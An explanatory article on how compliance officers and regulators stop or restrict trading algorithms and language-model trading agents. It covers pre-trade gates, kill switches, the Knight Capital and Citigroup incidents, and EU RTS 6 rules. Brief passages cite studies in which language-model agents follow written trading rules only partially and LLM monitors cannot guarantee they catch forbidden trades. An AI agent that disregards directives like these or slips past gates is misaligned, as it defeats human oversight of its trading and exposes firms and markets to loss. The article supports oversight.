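# Human override of automated trading: how compliance officers and regulators impose immediate bans and new rules on trading algorithms and AI agents

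## How an automated order reaches the market and where people can stop it

Automated trading is the buying and selling of shares, futures and other financial instruments by software that sets at least some of the terms of each order, such as its timing, price or quantity. ESMA, the European Union's securities supervisor, described professional trading without algorithms as an exception in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). Some of this software follows fixed instructions, some uses models trained on past data, and some now runs on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examined 26 options-trading systems that use language models and found that 17 could execute a trade with no mandatory human step. A *trading agent* is software of any of these kinds that decides on and places orders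 without a person approving each one.

People still have to overrule such software sometimes. Suppose a compliance officer at an investment bank learns from the lending department at 10:40 a.m. that a listed brewer is about to default on a loan. The public does not know this, so she must instruct the bank's agents to stop trading the brewer's shares at once. Her instruction is a *directive*, an instruction from an authorised person or body that changes what a trading agent may do. This type of directive is a *trading ban*, which forbids trading in a named security, or by a named agent, firm or account, from a stated moment. How much trading the ban prevents depends on where it takes effect along an order's path to the market.

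### From signal to exchange

The path begins with a signal, which is information that suggests a trade, such as a price movement or a news report. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model agents as running in a loop: they take in market information, draw on stored experience, reason their way to a candidate action and turn it into orders. The logic that leads from signal to trade is called the strategy. Suppose one strategy calls for buying 10,000 of the brewer's shares. The officer could have someone switch that strategy off or cut its news feed, but other agents at the bank, using other signals, would go on buying the same shares, and any order the strategy had already passed on would still go ahead.

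The order then goes to the order management system, which tracks the firm's orders. An execution algorithm often splits a large order, so it might divide the 10,000 shares (the parent order) into child orders of 500 and send them over the morning. A person can cancel the parent order to stop any child orders not yet sent, but must separately cancel those already at the exchange. The strategy may also create a new parent order a second later.

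Before an order leaves the firm, it should go through a *gate*, which is code outside the agent that checks each order and can reject it. These checks are called *pre-trade controls*. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, requires firms in the EU and the UK to apply several, including limits on an order's price, value and volume. *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), by the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, covered ten firms that trade on their own account. Many of them ran the checks on an internal server, so that an order that failed a check could not get past the firm's own gateway.

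For the brewer, the gate is the best place to act because one entry there stops every agent whose orders pass through it, whatever the agent's reason for trading. The entry can't stop an order that already passed at 10:39, or orders from a desk with its own connection to the market. Some trading systems may also have no gate. Wang and Saxena found that only 10 of the 22 language-model systems in their sample that could place orders enforced a pre-trade limit outside the model.

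Some pre-trade controls are *hard blocks*, which a trader cannot override, and others are *soft blocks*, warnings that hold an order until the trader dismisses them. ESMA does not accept a control as hard if the trading desk can override it or get an order past it by splitting it into smaller orders. A ban has to be a hard block, since a soft one would leave the decision with the trader. Soft blocks also depend on someone watching a screen. If an agent sends orders unattended, a warning holds the order until a person notices, or doesn't stop it at all if the software can dismiss the warning itself.

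Unless the bank is a member of the exchange, its order goes next to a broker. A report by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on the stock and options markets of early 2021 describes the same route for private investors, whose brokers send their orders on to an exchange or another trading centre. The broker also has a gate, because the SEC's market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers to maintain controls that aim to reject orders above preset credit limits and orders in securities that the customer may not trade. With narrow exceptions, the broker alone must manage these controls. A broker can therefore enforce a ban on a customer whose own gate has failed, if somebody has told the broker about the ban. But it can check only the orders sent through it, so if a customer uses two brokers, both need to act.

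The exchange is the last place where people can stop an order. On CME Group's futures exchanges, authorised staff can use a *kill switch*, which blocks new orders and cancels waiting ones. According to CME Group's *Enforcing Kill Switch*, it works at three levels: a single connection, a trading firm, or a clearing firm together with all the firms whose trades it clears. A block at one level stays until someone lifts it at that level, whatever happens at the others. The switch cannot be limited to one product, so it is too broad for a ban on a single security. A firm can instead telephone the exchange's command centre and ask it to cancel one trader's orders in one product. Staff there verify the caller's identity and confirm the orders before acting, according to CME Group's *Support from the CME Global Command Center (GCC)*. Neither method affects orders at another company's exchange. *Best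 Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry's trade association, FIA, treats the kill switch as a last resort, for use when other controls have failed or are not feasible.

### What stays live after the agent stops

Suppose someone simply shuts down the agent at 10:42. By then it has bought 4,000 shares. Two more orders for 500 shares each are waiting at the exchange for a seller, and another is on its way there.

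The two waiting orders are *resting orders*, meaning orders that have reached the exchange but have not been executed. The exchange holds them independently of the software that sent them, so they can execute an hour later with nobody watching. Even if CME Group closes a firm's port because of harmful behaviour, the firm's resting orders stay active unless the firm uses cancel-on-disconnect, a service that cancels orders when a connection drops. According to CME Group's *Cancel on Disconnect*, the service does not cancel orders marked as good until cancelled or good until a given date, which can wait for days. Customers who reach the exchange through a broker have even less protection. FIA notes that if they lose their connection to the broker, they typically have to ask it to cancel their orders manually.

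The bank needs *kill functionality* here, the ability to cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders at once, which EU and UK law requires. The exchange may not be able to cancel every order immediately. According to CME Group's *Kill Switch* page, new orders are blocked in under a second, but cancellations may take longer. The switch does not cancel mass quotes (batches of prices that market makers post together), and it does not cancel resting orders while a market is closed or in the last 30 seconds before it opens. On the futures exchange of Cboe, another US operator, activating the switch causes the exchange to reject new orders, but cancelling open orders is optional, according to Cboe's *Kill Switch Control*. The block also ends when the exchange restarts its system for the next trading segment, so a ban that relied on it alone could expire without anyone lifting it.

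A cancellation can also arrive too late. In an example from OnixS's *Appendix D*, a guide to the FIX messaging standard that trading systems use to exchange orders, a firm tries to cancel an order for 10,000. An execution of 3,000 crosses the cancel request in transit. Another 5,000 execute while the request is pending, which completes the order, so the exchange rejects the cancellation. Cboe's *Cancel Reject Message Fields* lists a standard code for this, reason 0, "Too late to cancel". A firm can therefore treat an order as cancelled only once the exchange confirms it.

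Whoever writes a ban has to decide how it treats existing positions as well as new orders. A complete ban would lock the bank into its 4,000 shares. To avoid this problem, many restrictions are *close-only*: the firm may reduce existing positions but may not open new ones. FIA describes kill switches that let risk-reducing orders through and stop the rest. In *AllPath*, Zhang and Li (2026) describe a language-model agent that trades with simulated money. They exempt the closing of option positions from the gate's value caps because they consider a gate that can trap its operator in a position to be a hazard itself. For the brewer, however, a close-only ban would be a mistake, because the ban is meant to stop the bank from selling the shares before news of the default gets out. The bank has to keep them and bear the loss.

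### A ban compared with a new rule

The officer's ban is easy for a gate to apply because every order names its security. The gate checks that name against a list of banned securities and rejects the order if it finds a match. A ban only takes actions away from the agent, so the gate can enforce it with little information beyond the order itself.

*Rule injection* means adding a rule to a running system that nobody encoded when building or training it. Suppose the officer instead bans agents from buying a company's shares in the two days before the bank publishes research on that company. A buy order includes the company's name but not the publication date. Someone has to connect the gate to the research department's calendar, write the test, and decide what should happen when the calendar has no entry. Until then, nothing enforces the rule, and the agents may break it without the system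 having the data to detect the breach.

Some apparent bans, such as close-only, work like new rules. To apply close-only, a gate must determine whether a sale reduces a holding or sells shares the firm does not own, which requires a current figure for the firm's position. FIA cautions that accurate start-of-day positions are hard to obtain promptly when a firm trades through several channels. In an emergency, it may be better to impose a cruder ban that the gate can enforce immediately, such as one on every company the research department covers, and narrow it once the data are in place. Until then, the gate will reject some lawful trades.

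### Trading, risk management and compliance

The person who knows that a trade must stop often cannot stop it. Traders run the agents and answer for the results. Risk managers limit how much the firm can lose. The *compliance function* checks that the firm obeys the law and the rules of the exchanges. Its work includes tracking forbidden securities, assessing suspicious trades and reporting them to the authorities. ESMA expects the three to set pre-trade controls together. Risk management contributes the firm's overall risk limits, compliance contributes the legal constraints, and trading contributes its knowledge of the market and the needs of the business. The US rule in the Code of Federal Regulations similarly separates financial controls, which cap a broker's exposure, from regulatory controls, which block orders the law forbids.

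The European Commission's regulation requires the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk function to monitor it in real time. Compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the algorithm operates, and at all times they must have either direct access to the kill functionality or contact with someone who has it. The officer in the example may therefore depend on a colleague to carry out her ban, and she may not know what to ask for. The FCA found that compliance staff at some firms had very strong technical knowledge, but that certain staff at others had only a weak grasp of the pre-trade controls and how they worked.

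### How different agents take a new rule

A fixed algorithm follows written instructions, so a programmer can add a rule by changing the code. The new rule is exact, and other people can read it. But such an edit is normally a *material change*, meaning one that may alter the algorithm's behaviour, risk or compliance. Material changes need testing and approval, which take too long for an immediate ban. ESMA also suggests considering a retest after changes to risk controls. Adding a name to an existing list of banned securities arguably uses the control rather than changing it, so firms have good reason to build the list before they need it.

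A trained model, such as a neural network that learned from past prices, has no line of code that determines how it trades the brewer. To change the model itself, engineers have to retrain it to avoid the trade and then test whether it does. ESMA lists retraining among the changes that merit fresh tests. Even successful retraining only makes the model likely to avoid the trade, which is not enough to enforce a ban.

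A language-model agent can take a new rule as text within seconds, without a programmer, but it is less certain to follow it. *LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five language models followed written trading rules over about 30 days in live markets with simulated money. The models scored between 0.61 and 0.87 out of 1 for satisfying the rules. The scores also count lower-priority preferences, so not every shortfall is a breach of a prohibition, but a compliance officer could hardly rely on these models to comply. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated trading sessions, a one-sentence reminder about conduct made one model less likely to buy from its own sell order, while a gate eliminated such trades.

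Having a second language model screen the first one's orders does not help much either. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) argues that even if such a filter stopped 99.9% of forbidden trades, the firm could not guarantee that it would stop the next one. A gate can give that guarantee for any kind of agent, as long as it works correctly, every order passes through it, and it can compute whether an order breaks the rule. The last condition excludes many rules. No order field shows whether a trade is based on a rumour, for example, so written instructions and human review may be the only ways to enforce "Do not trade on rumours."

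Past attempts to override trading agents differ in technology and legal setting, but the same four questions apply to each. What exactly did the directive forbid, and did it cover resting orders and existing positions? How much time passed between the decision and the last order it should have stopped? Who had the authority to issue it, and to lift it? What did the firm or the regulator record? On the last question, the European Commission already requires firms to be able to establish who made any material change to trading software, who approved it, when it was made and what it consisted of.

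## Knight Capital in 2012: a firm with no procedure for stopping its system

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million because its software sent millions of unintended orders to the market. Staff noticed a problem soon after trading opened, but the orders continued for about 45 minutes. The most detailed public account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which settled the SEC's case against the firm.

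### How old code came back into use

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its SMARS router took parent orders from elsewhere in the firm, split them into child orders and sent these to exchanges and other trading venues. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) planned to launch a scheme on 1 August for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new code so that SMARS could take part.

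Knight intended the new code to replace Power Peg, a function it had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. To activate the new code, Knight reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. A flag is a yes-or-no setting sent with an order. Reusing it was safe only if Knight had removed Power Peg from every server.

Power Peg also no longer stopped when an order was complete. It used to count the shares traded for each parent order and stop sending child orders once the parent was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. If activated after that, the function would keep sending child orders indefinitely.

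From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on SMARS's eight servers, and a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody compared the versions running on the servers.

### What staff saw and did

The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m. As SMARS processed some customers' orders for early trading, an internal system began emailing a group of staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not generally read such messages when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the open or used them later to find the fault.

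At 9:30 seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg, which processed 212 customer orders that morning. SMARS turned them into millions of child orders, which produced about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares. Another part of Knight's order-handling system had recorded the customers' orders as complete, but that information never reached SMARS.

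Senior staff noticed a large position building at the open in an internal account, the 33 Account. It held, among other things, trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account, but no software enforced it. The firm's main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades had happened. It did not display the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where they came from.

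The SEC's findings give no clock times between the open and the end of the episode, but press reports give some. The exchange's chief executive said the exchange contacted Knight "within minutes" of the open, according to *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* by Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report based on unnamed sources and quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012), the call came at about 9:35, and Knight's traders and their supervisors struggled to work out which of their systems was at fault. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues found that volume on the exchange peaked at 9:58, at about six times its recent average, and was close to normal by 10:15.

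Meanwhile, Knight's technology staff tried to repair the system while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers began running Power Peg, as the eighth already was. The SEC found that this made the problem worse but did not say when the removal took place, so there is no way to tell how much of the damage followed from it.

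It is also unclear who stopped the orders. The SEC wrote that Knight stopped sending them, while the *Journal*'s sources said the exchange called several times before deciding to shut the firm off. In both accounts, about 40 minutes passed between the exchange's first call and the return to normal volume.

By then Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and had sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion in 74 others. Goldman Sachs agreed to buy Knight's accumulated shares at a discount, according to Silver-Greenberg and colleagues. Knight first estimated its loss at $440 million and later reported $461.1 million (Wagner, 2012, *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*). Other investors traded at distorted prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume.

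### The market access rule

The SEC brought its case under Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which it had adopted in November 2010. One of the rule's main targets was "naked" access, in which a broker let customers send unchecked orders to an exchange under the broker's name. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) gave the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

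The rule's pre-trade controls must therefore run automatically, and they cover a broker's own trading as well as its customers'. SEC staff rejected "chase and cancel" systems in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014). These systems let a forbidden order through and immediately try to cancel it, but the order might execute first.

The rule requires the broker to have "direct and exclusive control" of these checks. Only the broker's own staff may adjust them, for instance by changing a customer's credit limit during the day, because a customer who could do so would be policing itself. The broker may use software from an independent supplier but remains responsible for whether it works. The one exception is that a broker may, by written contract, pass some regulatory checks, such as blocking securities that an end customer may not trade, to a customer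 that is itself a registered broker and knows the end customer better. Financial limits must stay with the broker providing access. When an order hits one of those limits, the broker may raise the limit where appropriate but must record why.

The SEC did not find that Knight had given up control of its checks. It found that the checks could not do their job, and that Knight had breached these parts of the rule:

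| Part of Rule 15c3-5 | What it requires | What the SEC found at Knight |
|---|---|---|
| (b) | A documented system of controls and supervisory procedures | An incomplete description of the controls, and inadequate procedures for installing code and responding to incidents |
| (c)(1)(i) | Checks that block orders above preset credit or capital limits | No firm-wide capital limit that could stop orders automatically |
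| (c)(1)(ii) | Checks that block erroneous orders | No adequate check between SMARS and the market |
| (e)(1) | A review of the controls at least once a year | Reviews that did not consider a malfunction in SMARS |
| (e)(2) | A yearly certificate from the chief executive that the controls comply | A certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" to comply |

Knight also broke two short-selling rules, because SMARS sent short sales without marking them as short and nobody had arranged to borrow the shares. The firm paid a $12 million penalty and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. This was the first case the SEC brought under the market access rule.

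The market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, remains in force in 2026. That June the SEC proposed repealing Rule 611, which broadly requires trading venues to prevent trades at worse prices than those displayed elsewhere. The SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) also lists Rule 15c3-5 for amendment, because that rule refers to Rule 611 in an exemption for brokers that route orders between venues. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation NMS Requirements* (2026) describes the amendment as a conforming change. Such a change would leave in place the requirements that Knight breached. The proposal set no date for a final vote, according to Finance Magnates' *The SEC Wants to Scrap a 20-Year Stock Rule* (2026).

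### Stopping before diagnosing

The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Without it, they searched for the cause while the system kept trading, adding an average of about $150 million of unwanted positions per minute.

Even without knowing about Power Peg, the flag or the eighth server, staff had strong grounds by about 9:35 to suspect that the firm was sending orders it did not intend. They needed to know only that much to stop the orders. Disconnecting the whole firm at 9:40 would have prevented more than three-quarters of the 45 minutes of unintended trading. It would also have made the later mistake of removing the new code harmless. Staff were guessing at the cause, and with the connection closed, orders resulting from a wrong guess would not have reached the market.

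Such a stop has to work outside the system it is meant to stop. Power Peg's share counter was part of the router, and an edit to the router broke it. Knight's other checks came before SMARS and were applied to 212 ordinary customer orders. SMARS then created new orders, so no earlier check could have caught its errors. Varma, in *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, doubts that SMARS needed its own checks, because code that only other code can call does not normally repeat them. He compares it to making every routine in a program verify the user's password again. That is sensible for code that passes orders along unchanged, but a gate has to come after the last component that can generate an order.

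One of Knight's trading groups had a system that automatically shut down certain strategies when they breached their profit-and-loss limits, but nothing similar covered SMARS. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks quoted prices based on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that desk's system but did not check whether its controls could stop erroneous orders from other systems.

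A kill switch also needs regular testing, or it becomes dormant code like Power Peg, which nobody had run for years and which no longer worked as designed. European law has since made kill functionality compulsory, but a firm may still find in an emergency that its switch fails to cut one connection, or that nobody on duty has permission to use it.

The drawbacks of stopping may explain some of the hesitation. Knight was a market maker, a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell shares, and market makers must stay open for business unless there is a major error, according to Fortune's *Why Knight won't be the only one* (2012). Knight's chief executive later objected that a kill switch run by the market might halt all of a firm's trading when only one area was faulty, as IEEE Spectrum's *"Knuckleheads" in IT Responsible for Errant Trading, Knight Capital CEO Claims* reported. His objection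 had some merit, because SMARS handled perhaps a tenth of Knight's trading, and disconnecting it alone would have spared most of the business. But that required knowing that SMARS was the source, and staff did not. A firm could set a time limit in advance, so that staff disconnect everything if they cannot identify the faulty system within, say, two minutes.

### How reliable the SEC's account is

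Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. Until May 2026, the SEC would not settle a case involving a sanction unless the firm promised not to deny the allegations publicly, according to The National Law Review's *A Major Change in SEC Enforcement Settlements* (2026). Knight's silence since the settlement is therefore not evidence that it agreed with the findings.

In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*, published on Kitchen Soap in 2013, a web operations engineer raises a broader objection. The SEC's job was to compare Knight's actions with the rules, whereas explaining an accident requires finding out why people's actions made sense to them at the time. The SEC observed that a second reviewer could have spotted the missed server, but this does not explain why the technician believed that all eight servers had the new code. The engineer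 also suspects the SEC of judging Knight's controls by their outcome, a standard by which they were adequate the day before the accident. He defends the removal of the new code too, because going back to the last working version is a normal response when trouble follows an update.

The objection is a good one, and it limits what anyone can learn from the case. The SEC's findings do not show whether staff thought of disconnecting the system or, if they did, what held them back. They may have had no quick way to do it, or they may have had the means but lacked the authority or feared breaching the firm's duties as a market maker. A better switch would solve only the first of these problems.

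The case for stopping the system before diagnosing the fault still holds, because it depends on very little of the disputed account. Press reports, which drew on the exchange and on Knight employees, agree that the orders continued while people looked for the source. Kitchen Soap strengthens the case by arguing that diagnosis in an emergency depends on improvisation and experience, which nobody can write down beforehand. If so, a firm can't count on a quick diagnosis and needs a stop that works without one. The same argument is also a reason not to rely on the written procedures that the SEC found missing. Written instructions on when to disconnect would have helped Knight's staff on 1 August only if the staff had practised using them and trusted that nobody would punish them for a false alarm.

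## Citigroup's 2022 error and the European rules on blocks and kill functionality

Citigroup's London broker had many of the automatic checks that Knight lacked. On 2 May 2022 those checks stopped most of a mistaken order worth $444 billion, but the firm still sold $1.4 billion of European shares when it had meant to sell $58 million. The trader who entered the order had clicked past a list of 711 warnings, but later noticed the mistake and cancelled the order about 14 minutes after it began to trade.

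### How $58 million became $444 billion

According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the firm had received a request to sell 24,800 futures contracts on the MSCI World Index, which tracks shares worldwide. The deal would leave the firm exposed to a fall in the index, so a trader set out to hedge by selling European shares, starting with $58 million worth.

It was a public holiday in the UK, and a spreadsheet tool for working out which shares to sell was unavailable. The trader therefore entered the trade directly into PTE, the desk's order management system. The screen had one field for the value of the basket in dollars and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field, and each unit was worth about $7,684. This created sell orders in 349 stocks across 13 countries.

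The trader did check the total, but in a field that multiplied the number of units by a price from an outside data feed. The feed was down, so PTE substituted a price of −1 and the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

### Blocks that stopped only part of the basket

At 08:56, PTE displayed a single pop-up with 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms, 65 of the warnings were hard blocks and the rest were soft. The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and chose the first without reading the whole list.

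The hard blocks rejected any single order above $2 billion or 200 million shares, which removed 58 orders. PTE kept the other 291. A second pop-up correctly gave their total value as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The orders then went to CitiSmart, the firm's execution system. There, an algorithm split each one into small pieces to sell over the day in line with the stock's usual trading volume. The FCA traced the basket through the firm's systems:

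| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket entered in PTE | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by PTE's hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by CitiSmart (missing data or closed markets) | 7 | $7 billion |
| Passed to the algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended by CitiSmart after they began to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

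Fifty-eight rejections in one basket were strong evidence that the other orders were wrong too, but PTE had no hard limit on the whole basket. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since May 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error, but the bank had not added it to the European version of the same software. London had only a soft limit of $100 million. Its warning appeared at the bottom of the list and showed that the basket's value "cannot be found", because market data was missing.

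A second hard limit rejected orders larger than 95% of a stock's average daily volume. It applied to orders sent straight to the market, but not to those sent through CitiSmart's algorithms. The FCA found that either limit would have cancelled the entire basket. A compliance officer's ban can fail in the same way if it is applied at one desk but not at another that uses the same software.

### Fourteen minutes to cancel

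Two teams should have caught the error before the trader did. The team that normally watched CitiSmart's alerts was on leave and handed over at 08:48 to a desk that mainly looked after outside clients' orders. Eight minutes later, that desk received 284 alerts within six seconds, one for each order above $25 million, followed by notices of suspended orders. Its staff escalated none of them. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares was just over 4% below its previous close. Staff on the covering desk called other trading desks and searched newswires for the cause of the fall, while clients asked them what was happening.

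The second team monitored the firm's trading for signs of disorder, but its software filtered out all but eight of the alerts. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. Nobody replied, and the team followed up four hours later.

The trader found the error by chance. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the trader opened the firm's risk system at 09:07 to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's deal. The system should have shown a long position of about $1.1 billion, but it showed a short position of $800 million that was growing fast. The trader went back to PTE and, after several attempts, cancelled the basket at 09:10:30. It had taken about ten minutes to discover the error and another three and a half to cancel the basket. Neither regulator's account of that morning includes any use of the firm's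 kill functionality.

The error cost Citigroup $48 million. In May 2024 the FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33,880,000, each after a 30% discount for settling. This was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA.

### Earlier failures at the same firm

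The Prudential Regulation Authority's case covered four years, and some of the earlier episodes are more directly relevant to human override than the mistyped basket.

In May 2021 Citigroup's router began sending about 600 orders a second in one stock. The exchange spotted the problem at 14:27. A Citigroup IT support team could cancel the parent order but first asked the execution desk for approval, and the cancellation was not complete until 14:45. By then the router had generated more than a million child orders. The problem began in January, when the business asked technology staff to switch off a check that another system already performed. A software bug also switched off three other checks, including the one for duplicate orders. Staff monitoring the algorithm saw no alert because one of the disabled checks was supposed to produce it.

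In November 2020, a change to PTE mistakenly applied to baskets that the firm traded for itself. Technology staff had meant it to keep clients' orders within the clients' price limits, and nobody told the trading desk about it. A pop-up warned one trader, who closed it and later said that such pop-ups were common. The trader noticed the new limit only because the orders were taking so long to fill. The loss was small, but the episode is a clear example of rule injection going wrong, because a sensible rule covered too many orders and the trading desk didn't know about it.

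Other changes were made late or without approval, or stayed in place too long. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders changed the maximum value in an automated quoting system about 985 times without the committee approval required by the firm's policy. The traders did not know they needed approval. In 2020, internal auditors found that technology staff had still not made one limit change six months after it was requested.

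CitiSmart had a control that suspended trading in a stock after its price moved by 5%. Staff raised the threshold to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it again until after the error in May 2022. At 5%, the control would have suspended more of the mistaken orders. An emergency change like this needs an end date, or at least a date on which somebody must decide whether to keep it.

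Citigroup changed its controls faster after the error. Within four days it had cut the hard limit on a single order from $2 billion to $250 million and returned the price threshold to 5%. Within 11 days it had added the missing hard limits on basket value and daily volume. The new basket limit is $4 billion, nearly 70 times what the trader meant to sell, so another control would still have to stop a smaller typing error.

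### What kill functionality must do

The two regulators fined Citigroup under their own rulebooks, but the detailed European requirements are in RTS 6, a regulation that has applied since January 2018. It supplements MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms and trading venues. The UK kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU. According to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, it operates there alongside the FCA's own rules on market conduct.

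Article 12, which requires kill functionality, covers the firm's own orders and its clients' orders on every venue where the firm trades. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm behind each order and the trader, desk or client responsible for it. With that information, staff can cancel one agent's orders and leave the rest in place.

Article 12 deals only with orders the firm has already sent. An agent that is still running can replace a cancelled order within milliseconds, so a firm might comply with the article and still be unable to enforce a ban. Article 14, on business continuity, covers part of the gap. It requires the firm to have documented arrangements for shutting down an algorithm or a whole trading system, a policy on using the kill functionality, and another way to manage any leftover orders and positions. The firm must be able to shut down without creating disorderly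 trading, and must review and test these arrangements every year.

Article 15(5) comes closest to a ban on one security. A firm that becomes aware that a trader does not have permission to trade an instrument must automatically block or cancel that trader's orders in it. A firm could use this mechanism for an immediate ban by letting compliance staff withdraw every trader's permission to trade a security, such as the brewer's shares, at the same time. The ban would reach the agents only if the gate linked each agent's orders to a trader whose permissions it checks.

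ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer to a question about Article 12, allows a firm to combine switches and procedures to suit its systems instead of relying on a single button. One decision by the firm should still be able to trigger the immediate withdrawal of all its orders, or of any subset.

Relying on procedures is reasonable for a bank with many systems, but it makes the speed of the stop depend on people. If a bank has six order systems and a different person controls the switch for each, the stop is complete only when the slowest person has acted. Citigroup took 18 minutes to end its runaway order of May 2022 after the exchange noticed it, even though it was one parent order in one router. A firm can find out whether its procedures are fast enough only by timing a rehearsal.

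### Who can reach the switch

Article 2 requires that compliance staff have access to the kill functionality, or to someone who has it, and contact with the people responsible for each system or algorithm. If a firm outsources compliance, the outside staff must get the same information as its own employees would. Article 3 adds that compliance and risk staff need enough authority to challenge the people running the algorithms when trading looks disorderly or abusive. However, the firm decides whether a compliance officer may order a stop over the objections of the head of trading. If it has not decided this beforehand, the officer will have to negotiate while the agents continue to trade.

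Article 18, however, requires a firm to restrict the number of people with critical access to its systems, be able to identify all of them and monitor what they do. Restricting access is sensible for a switch that can take the whole firm out of the market, but it also means that one absence can leave nobody able to press it. Citigroup had arranged cover for its absent monitoring team, but the covering desk did not ordinarily watch for suspensions of the firm's own orders and missed them.

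There is little evidence of how this works in practice. *Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II*, a study in the *Journal of Financial Regulation and Compliance*, draws on interviews with 19 people in 2021, including 13 senior staff of investment firms and three regulators. One senior manager thought that very few people other than traders and developers could explain even in basic terms what each algorithm did. A compliance professional doubted that colleagues could act as an independent check, since most had no background in algorithmic trading and relied on what the programmers told them. He preferred to recruit former traders or programmers.

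Several interviewees' firms had a kill switch, which at some was built into the automated trading process and at others was a chain of people who would step in. One manager said his firm had no kill switch as such because it did not trade on its own account. His reasoning was probably mistaken if the firm used algorithms to execute clients' orders, because Article 12 covers those too.

The interviews never covered whether compliance staff could get access to the switch. The study can only guess why, suggesting that the firms may never have used or tested it, or that interviewees were reluctant to discuss the subject. The author found the interviewees through professional contacts, so their answers cannot show how common any of these problems are.

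The FCA found related weaknesses in its 2025 review. Some firms had not documented who owned their pre-trade controls, and some inventories of algorithms did not list who was approved to operate them. An officer at such a firm might have the right to stop an agent but not know whom to call. The FCA asked two firms for attestations, or formal assurances that they were fixing the problems (*Information on algorithmic trading controls*, 2025).

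### Releasing a blocked order

RTS 6 also lets firms override blocks that turn out to be wrong or too strict. Under Article 15(6), a firm may release a blocked order only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the release, and a designated person must authorise it. ESMA expects firms to put the procedure in writing, along with what staff should do when blocks trigger repeatedly.

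Article 15(6) gives compliance officers no role in releasing blocked orders. That makes sense for limits on order size, where risk managers are the experts, but works badly for a ban based on confidential information. A risk manager who sees only that an order for the brewer's shares is small and well priced has no reason to refuse its release. A firm can solve this by allowing only a named compliance officer to authorise the release of orders blocked by a compliance ban.

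To stop runaway algorithms, Article 15(3) requires a firm to count how many times a strategy repeats and to disable the system automatically after a set number of executions. The system stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

Resubmitting a rejected order can also cause losses, as it did at Citigroup in May 2018. A client wanted the firm to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, to move a holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its limit of €20 million. Staff split the purchase in two and resent the first part, for 2 million shares, but did not notice the rejected sale until after the closing auction. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and the firm lost $2.7 million. Article 15(6) did not apply because the limit was the exchange's and not the firm's, but the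 same error could happen with any block if the person releasing an order does not know that another order was meant to offset it.

### What ESMA accepts as a hard block

ESMA's briefing of February 2026 is non-binding guidance for national regulators on how to judge compliance with RTS 6. It grew out of a 2024 review of pre-trade controls, which followed a flash crash in the Nordic markets in 2022. Citigroup's basket had traded in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, among other countries.

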